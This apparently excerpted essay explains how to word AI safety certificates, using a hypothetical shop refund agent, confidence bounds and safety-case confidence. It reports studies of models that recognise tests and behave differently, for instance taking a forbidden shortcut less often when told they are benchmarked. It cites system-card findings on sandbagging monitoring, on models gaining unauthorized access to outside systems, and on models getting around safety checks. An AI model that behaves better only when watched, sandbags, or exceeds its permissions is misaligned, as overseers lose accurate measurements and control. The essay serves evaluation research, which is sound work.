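Current models often recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the effect in 37 open models from seven families and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic.

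Recognizing a test matters to a certificate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, compared episodes by whether the model's visible reasoning mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes that mentioned one and 39% of those that did not, and two other open-weight models also did better when they suspected a test. If the refund agent's harm rates differed in the same ratio, an upper bound of 0.994% in a test it had recognized would correspond to 1.6% in real use. However, suspicion was not randomly assigned. The most artificial-looking scenarios may also have had the most obvious hazards, which would make models more likely to be cautious even if they did not suspect a test.

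An experiment that varies only what the model is told avoids this problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment and reflects a few days' work, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

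Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. The two OpenAI researchers studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated produced no significant change. Telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, raising performance when the stated purpose was correct and lowering it when it was wrong. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" also hints at the test's purpose.

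A developer who knows that a model recognizes tests can't tell from this alone whether the measured harm rate is too low or too high. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a high awareness score to 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit. A high score means that readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction, and a reader would need both to adjust a bound on the harm rate.

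Some developers try to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated deployments brought all three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness to within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in production. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the model remarks on being tested at similar rates in safety evaluations and deployment traffic, except in tests of resistance to manipulation. These comparisons help identify unrealistic tests, but they are weaker evidence that harm rates match, because a model can recognize a test without remarking on it and can behave differently even when its rates of suspicion are equal. Hsu and Arnesen measure the difference in behavior directly, which is more informative but requires data from a model that people are already using.

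## How a safety certificate should be worded

The shop's manager has to judge the refund agent by a certificate that someone else wrote. If the certificate reads "safe, with 95% confidence", the manager may take the 95% as the chance that the agent is safe. Surveys suggest many people with statistical training would make the same mistake.

### How people read "95% confidence"

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. The first-years had not yet taken any course on drawing conclusions from samples. The questionnaire described a professor who reports that a 95% confidence interval for a mean runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents marked six statements true or false, and were told that "false" meant the statement does not follow from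 the professor's result. All six were false. The table gives the share of each group that marked each statement true.

| Statement, in brief | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The probability that the mean is exactly 0 is under 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The mean is probably not 0 | 73% | 68% | 86% |
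| There is a 95% probability that the mean is inside the interval | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

On average, the first-years accepted 3.51 of the six false statements, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Tossing a coin for each answer would give an average of three. Only three researchers rejected all six, and researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better than the others.

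The fifth statement is a problem for certificates because most testers would naturally report a result that way. Hoekstra and colleagues count it as false because it attaches the 95% to one finished interval. By that standard, a tester who writes "we are 95% confident that the harm rate is below 1%" has misread the test. Morey and colleagues point out that an early edition of a standard textbook by DeGroot made the same kind of claim, that an unknown mean lies in a finished interval "with confidence 0.95". The fourth edition drops the sentence and warns that this interpretation is not safe in general.

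Miller and Ulrich defend the survey's respondents on the grounds that some of the statements are true in another ordinary sense of "probability". Morey and colleagues, who ran the original survey, reply that nothing in the answers suggests respondents had that sense in mind. A simpler objection is that all six statements were false and nobody could answer "I don't know", so every wrong guess counted as a misinterpretation, and the first-years could do little but guess. The survey is good evidence that training does not give people a correct, shared reading of "95% confidence", but weaker evidence that they hold any particular wrong one.

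Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. About twelve of these, with over 5,700 participants, covered confidence intervals. Two Chinese studies reused the Dutch questionnaire, and in both about nine in ten respondents accepted at least one false statement. Someone answering by coin toss would do so 98% of the time, so this figure sounds worse than it is. Among American medical residents and nursing faculty, between 12% and 46% answered questions about intervals correctly, depending on the study.

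Some of the people who write these questionnaires disagree about the answers. A Spanish replication added two statements as correct answers, one of which Lytsy and colleagues dispute. In a survey of Greek medical residents, the "most correct" answer was that the true value had a 95% likelihood of falling inside the interval, which is the mistake that other surveys were designed to detect.

The way a result is reported makes some difference to how people interpret it. Lytsy and colleagues describe a comparison among Australian students who read about studies with non-significant results. Of these students, 39% concluded that there was no effect when they saw only the outcome of a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Similarly, a manager who sees only "pass" on a certificate may conclude that the agent does no harm. If the certificate gives the upper bound,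 the manager can at least see that some harm remains possible.

Some statisticians want to replace "confidence" with "compatibility". The tester would then write that 300 clean episodes are compatible with any harm rate up to about 1%. This wording usefully draws attention to the rates that the test has not excluded, without attaching a probability to them. But the certificate would still have to explain how the tester decided what counts as compatible, which means stating the 95% level.

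A better certificate would say how often a harmful agent would pass the test: "An agent that causes harm in 1% of episodes or more would pass this test less than one time in 20." This gives the same information as the confidence level and is clearly about the test. The review by Lytsy and colleagues excluded studies of laypeople, so it gives no direct evidence about how a shop manager would read this wording.

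### Thomas's risk quantification plot

A decision-maker can learn little from a single bound about what happens if the bound is wrong. Thomas makes this point about 95% lower bounds on a new policy's performance, and proposes a risk quantification plot. It shows the lower bound at every confidence level, with performance on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical.

Thomas drew the plot for the two policies in the digital marketing simulation. The old policy had produced 90% of the 100,000 trajectories, and a policy that chose between two groups of advertisements at random had produced the rest. The main figures, as click rates, are these:

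| Quantity | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Old policy, observed | 0.432% |
| New policy, 95% lower bound | 0.447% |
| New policy, estimate | 0.484% |
| New policy, near-true value from 2 million simulated runs | 0.4957% |

A decision-maker can see from the plot that the bound clears the old policy's rate at 95% confidence, and that the likely gain is larger than the bound suggests. Thomas calls this "exceptionally compelling evidence" for the new policy and reports that researchers at Adobe were using such plots to evaluate policies. (The dissertation gives the estimated improvement as 8%. The estimate is 12% above the old policy's rate and 8% above the lower bound.)

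The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the plot draws the old policy's rate as a plain line even though that rate is also an estimate. It is based on about 900,000 visits. If those visits were independent, chance could easily have moved the observed rate by 0.014 percentage points in either direction, and the new policy's lower bound is only 0.015 points above that rate. A fairer plot would show a margin of error around both policies' rates.

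The same idea works for the refund agent, with upper bounds on the harm rate in place of lower bounds on performance. After 300 clean episodes, they are:

| Confidence | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 80% | 0.54% |
| 90% | 0.76% |
| 95% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 2.3% |

The manager can now see the price of more confidence. At 99%, the test no longer supports a harm rate below 1%.

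Thomas warns that the bounds on the plot do not all hold at once with the stated confidence. Suppose the agent's true harm rate is 0.4%. It will complete 300 episodes without harm about 30% of the time, and in those cases the 50% bound will be wrong and the others right. All six bounds are right only when the 50% bound, the lowest, is right, which in the worst case happens in about half of tests.

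This matters most when a manager picks a row after seeing the results. A manager who had hoped for a harm rate below 0.5% could find that the test supports it at 78% confidence, and decide that 78% is enough after all. But a test's error rate applies only to a confidence level fixed beforehand. Before the test begins, the shop should therefore choose the row that will settle the decision, and the tester should record that choice on the certificate. The other rows are still useful as background.

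If the vertical axis is labeled "confidence", readers will probably take the curve's height at each point as the probability that the policy performs at least that well, which is the same mistake the executive makes. The label "how often bounds made this way are right" would be clumsier but less likely to be misread.

### Confidence in a whole argument

Every bound on the plot depends on the test's assumptions. A safety case makes those assumptions part of the argument, so it has to address doubts that no sample size can settle.

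Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with a published template for arguing that an AI model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Its main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rests on the claims that the model would not make conventional attackers more capable and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can make such claims without qualification, so Barrett and colleagues want the yes-or-no claim to come with a stated level of confidence.

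Barrett and colleagues divide the argument into components and estimate a probability for each. They use a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. In their version, language models fill the role of every expert. Barrett and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and could make the reasoning behind them easier to inspect than human experts' reasoning.

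They then combine the probabilities in two ways. One is to multiply them, which is correct if the components are independent. The other is to add up the doubts. If an assessor has 2% doubt about one component and 3% about another, the total doubt is at most 5%, whether or not the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component:

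0.993^7 ≈ 0.95, and 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

If each of the seven components had 95% confidence, the product would be about 70%. A complete safety case may have far more components. With fifty, each would need about 99.9% confidence for the product to reach 95%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for claims about the future, and they leave open whether a practical method exists. They note that supporting a claim with several different arguments might help. Two arguments that each leave 10% doubt would together leave 1%, but only if they fail independently.

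The refund certificate has the same structure on a smaller scale. After the clean test, an assessor with the uniform prior has 95.1% credence that the harm rate is below 1%, provided the test's assumptions hold. Suppose the assessor has 95% credence in each of four assumptions, such as that future customers resemble the test customers and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Adding the 5% doubt about each assumption to the 4.9% doubt left by the test leaves a credence of at least 75% that the harm rate is below 1%. A manager who thought the certificate's 95% already included doubt about the assumptions would be far too confident.

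The meaning of a figure like 75% is less clear. Barrett and colleagues follow the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby in defining confidence as a degree of belief in the main claim. But they then explain it with a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20, and describe the 95% as a property of the forecasting process, which is different from a degree of belief. The forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts that anyone can check. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable record of safety cases that turned out right or wrong, so their 95% can only be a belief.

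Using language models as the experts does not solve this problem. A panel of models can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and models with similar training are likely to make the same omissions. A developer could test the panel on past engineering safety cases with known outcomes. Until someone does, its estimates are opinions, even though their origin is documented.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize safety cases for advanced AI on different grounds. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, to argue that a finished model is fit for release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development,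 not because test planes have not crashed. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality that approves what the developer was going to do anyway.

They list assessing confidence among the normal features of a safety case, but one of their complaints applies to the seven-component calculation. In the cyber template, they point out, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. Putting a percentage on the claim does not supply that argument. The sum of doubts includes only those someone has written down, so a developer could raise the total confidence by leaving out a weak step.

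These numbers are most defensible when the developer uses them internally. With an estimate of 80% for one component and 99% for the rest, the developer can see where to work next, even if both figures are rough. Barrett and colleagues found that making the estimates was hard but could improve the safety case. A figure for the whole argument is much less useful to an outsider, who would learn more from a list of the main doubts and the name of whoever judged them acceptable.

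### What one developer writes

Developers of advanced AI models publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Safety statements from three of Anthropic's 2026 cards differ in what they are about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, says the model "poses very low alignment risk", meaning the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. This is worded as a claim about the policy, so it is false if the model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, says of another model, Claude Fable 5, "We assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk". This wording states a belief and identifies who holds it, and it would remain true even if the belief proved wrong.

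Both sentences presumably rest on the same kind of assessment, so the second is the better wording. Its drawback is that a company's statement about its own past opinion is hard to prove wrong. A reader would want to know both the judgment and what evidence would overturn it.

The other two statements come from Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). This statement reports what a procedure found, and its value depends on how likely the monitoring was to notice any sandbagging that occurred.

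Anthropic's experience shows how much that can matter. On July 30, the company described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent's help. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The statement "our search found three incidents" is still true, but "there were three incidents" was already false in July.

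The September card also reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught it getting around safety checks, or launching other agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is the closest of the four to a claim about how the policy behaves, but it covers only the cases caught by monitoring that internal use. The rate is also per completion, or single response, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If the cases were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of tasks with 200 completions each.

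The same card has a good example of how to revise a judgment. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and openly attributes the change to "our increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. More uncertainty can raise a rating only if the rating expresses a belief. However, the summary gives no number for either "low" or "very low", so readers can't tell how much the rating rose.

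Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also states its starting point openly. The first claim in its argument about sabotage is headed "Prior expectations" and draws on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards. The results of the alignment tests come second, which follows the Bayesian order of prior first, then evidence. All of these examples come from one company, so they don't show how other developers word their claims.

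### A certificate for the refund agent

"This policy is safe" leaves out nearly everything the manager needs. A full certificate for the refund agent could read as follows. "We" refers to the testers who sign it, and any details not given earlier in the example are invented.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Policy | Refund agent 2.3, with the model, prompt, software and settings in use on November 2, 2026. |
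| Harm | Paying a refund that the shop's rules of October 1, 2026 forbid, whatever the amount. |
| Threshold | Under 1% of conversations. The shop chose this figure, and a confidence level of 95%, before the test. |
| Test conversations | 300, a number we fixed in advance. Each began with a message drawn at random from those that different customers sent in September and October. A different paid actor continued each conversation. We reset the agent's memory and the database every time. |
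| Result | No wrongful refunds. |
| Bound | The 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 0.994%. An agent with a harm rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than one time in 20. An agent with a harm rate of 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time. |
| Candidates tried | The developer built six versions and chose this one using separate conversations. The developer confirms that no version, including this one, had taken this test before. |
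| Assumptions | Future customers will resemble those of September and October. The agent treats actors as it treats customers. Our auditors overlooked no wrongful refunds. We have not checked the first two. To check the third, we planted 60 wrongful refunds in the records, and the auditors found them all. |
| Who judged | Two auditors compared every payment with the rules. The shop pays them, and neither works for the developer. |
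| Withdrawal | We will withdraw this certificate if the developer changes the agent, if the shop changes its refund rules, or if an audit of the next 1,000 conversations finds seven or more wrongful refunds. It expires on May 2, 2027. |

The certificate contains neither the word "safe" nor any advice about whether to use the agent. That decision belongs to the shop, which knows what a wrongful refund costs and what it would do without the agent.

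Three of the rows address problems that a reader could not detect from the test results. The row on candidates is needed because a developer who tests many versions can get a bad one through by luck. The row on test conversations lets a second shop see that its own customers may differ from those in the test. The row on assumptions lists what the 95% does not cover. The testers cannot vouch for the number of candidates, so the certificate has to state who reported it. A public register where developers entered each test before it began would let readers check that number.

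Writing down the assumptions also shows that the original test left little margin for error, since its bound of 0.994% is barely below the 1% limit. The auditors found all 60 planted refunds, but at 95% confidence they could still be missing nearly 5% of wrongful refunds. If they did miss 5%, the upper bound on the true harm rate would be about 1.05%, and the agent would fail. With 400 clean conversations, the bound would be 0.75%, and it would stay below 1% even if the auditors missed a quarter of all wrongful refunds. A shop that takes its assumptions seriously should therefore audit the extra 100 conversations.

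The limit in the last row is seven because seven wrongful refunds in the combined record of 1,300 conversations would put the upper bound just over 1%. This rule makes mistakes in both directions. A good agent with a harm rate of 0.5% would lose its certificate about 24% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 1.5% would keep its certificate less than 1% of the time. The shop could choose a different limit, but it should do so before the audit, when nobody knows whom the choice would favor.

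### A shorter version for customers

The obvious objection to a certificate this detailed is that hardly anyone will read it. A customer who opens a chat window wants to know whether to trust the agent, and a ten-row table does not answer that. More detail may not help, since many trained researchers misread even a single interval. Long certificates may also become the paperwork that Feakins and colleagues warn about, which developers fill in and managers file.

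The objection is right about customers. It is much weaker for the manager, for an insurer or for a second shop that is thinking of buying the same agent. Each of these has money at stake, and any row of the table could change their decision. The full certificate takes a few minutes to read. The shop can publish it in full and put a short notice in front of it:

> Independent testers held 300 conversations with version 2.3 of this agent. The agent paid no refunds that our rules forbid. A test like this catches at least 19 out of 20 agents that make this mistake in 1 conversation in 100 or more. It often misses agents that make the mistake less often, and real customers may behave differently from our testers.

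Every sentence in the notice would still be true if the agent turned out to be bad. The first two report what happened, and the others describe the test and its limits. The notice gives no probability that this agent is good, because the test does not provide one.

Two shorter versions of the certificate could mislead customers. "No wrongful refunds in 300 test conversations" is true, but it encourages customers to think that the agent never pays wrongful refunds. "95% safe" is wrong whether customers take it to mean that the agent behaves well in 95% of conversations or that it has a 95% chance of being good.

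The third sentence is the notice's weak point, because some readers will take "stops 19 out of 20 bad agents" to mean "this agent has a 19 in 20 chance of being good", an error that appears repeatedly in the surveys. The shop could check how common this is by showing the notice to fifty customers and asking what they conclude about the agent. If many make the mistake, the shop should remove the sentence and give the error rate only in the full certificate.
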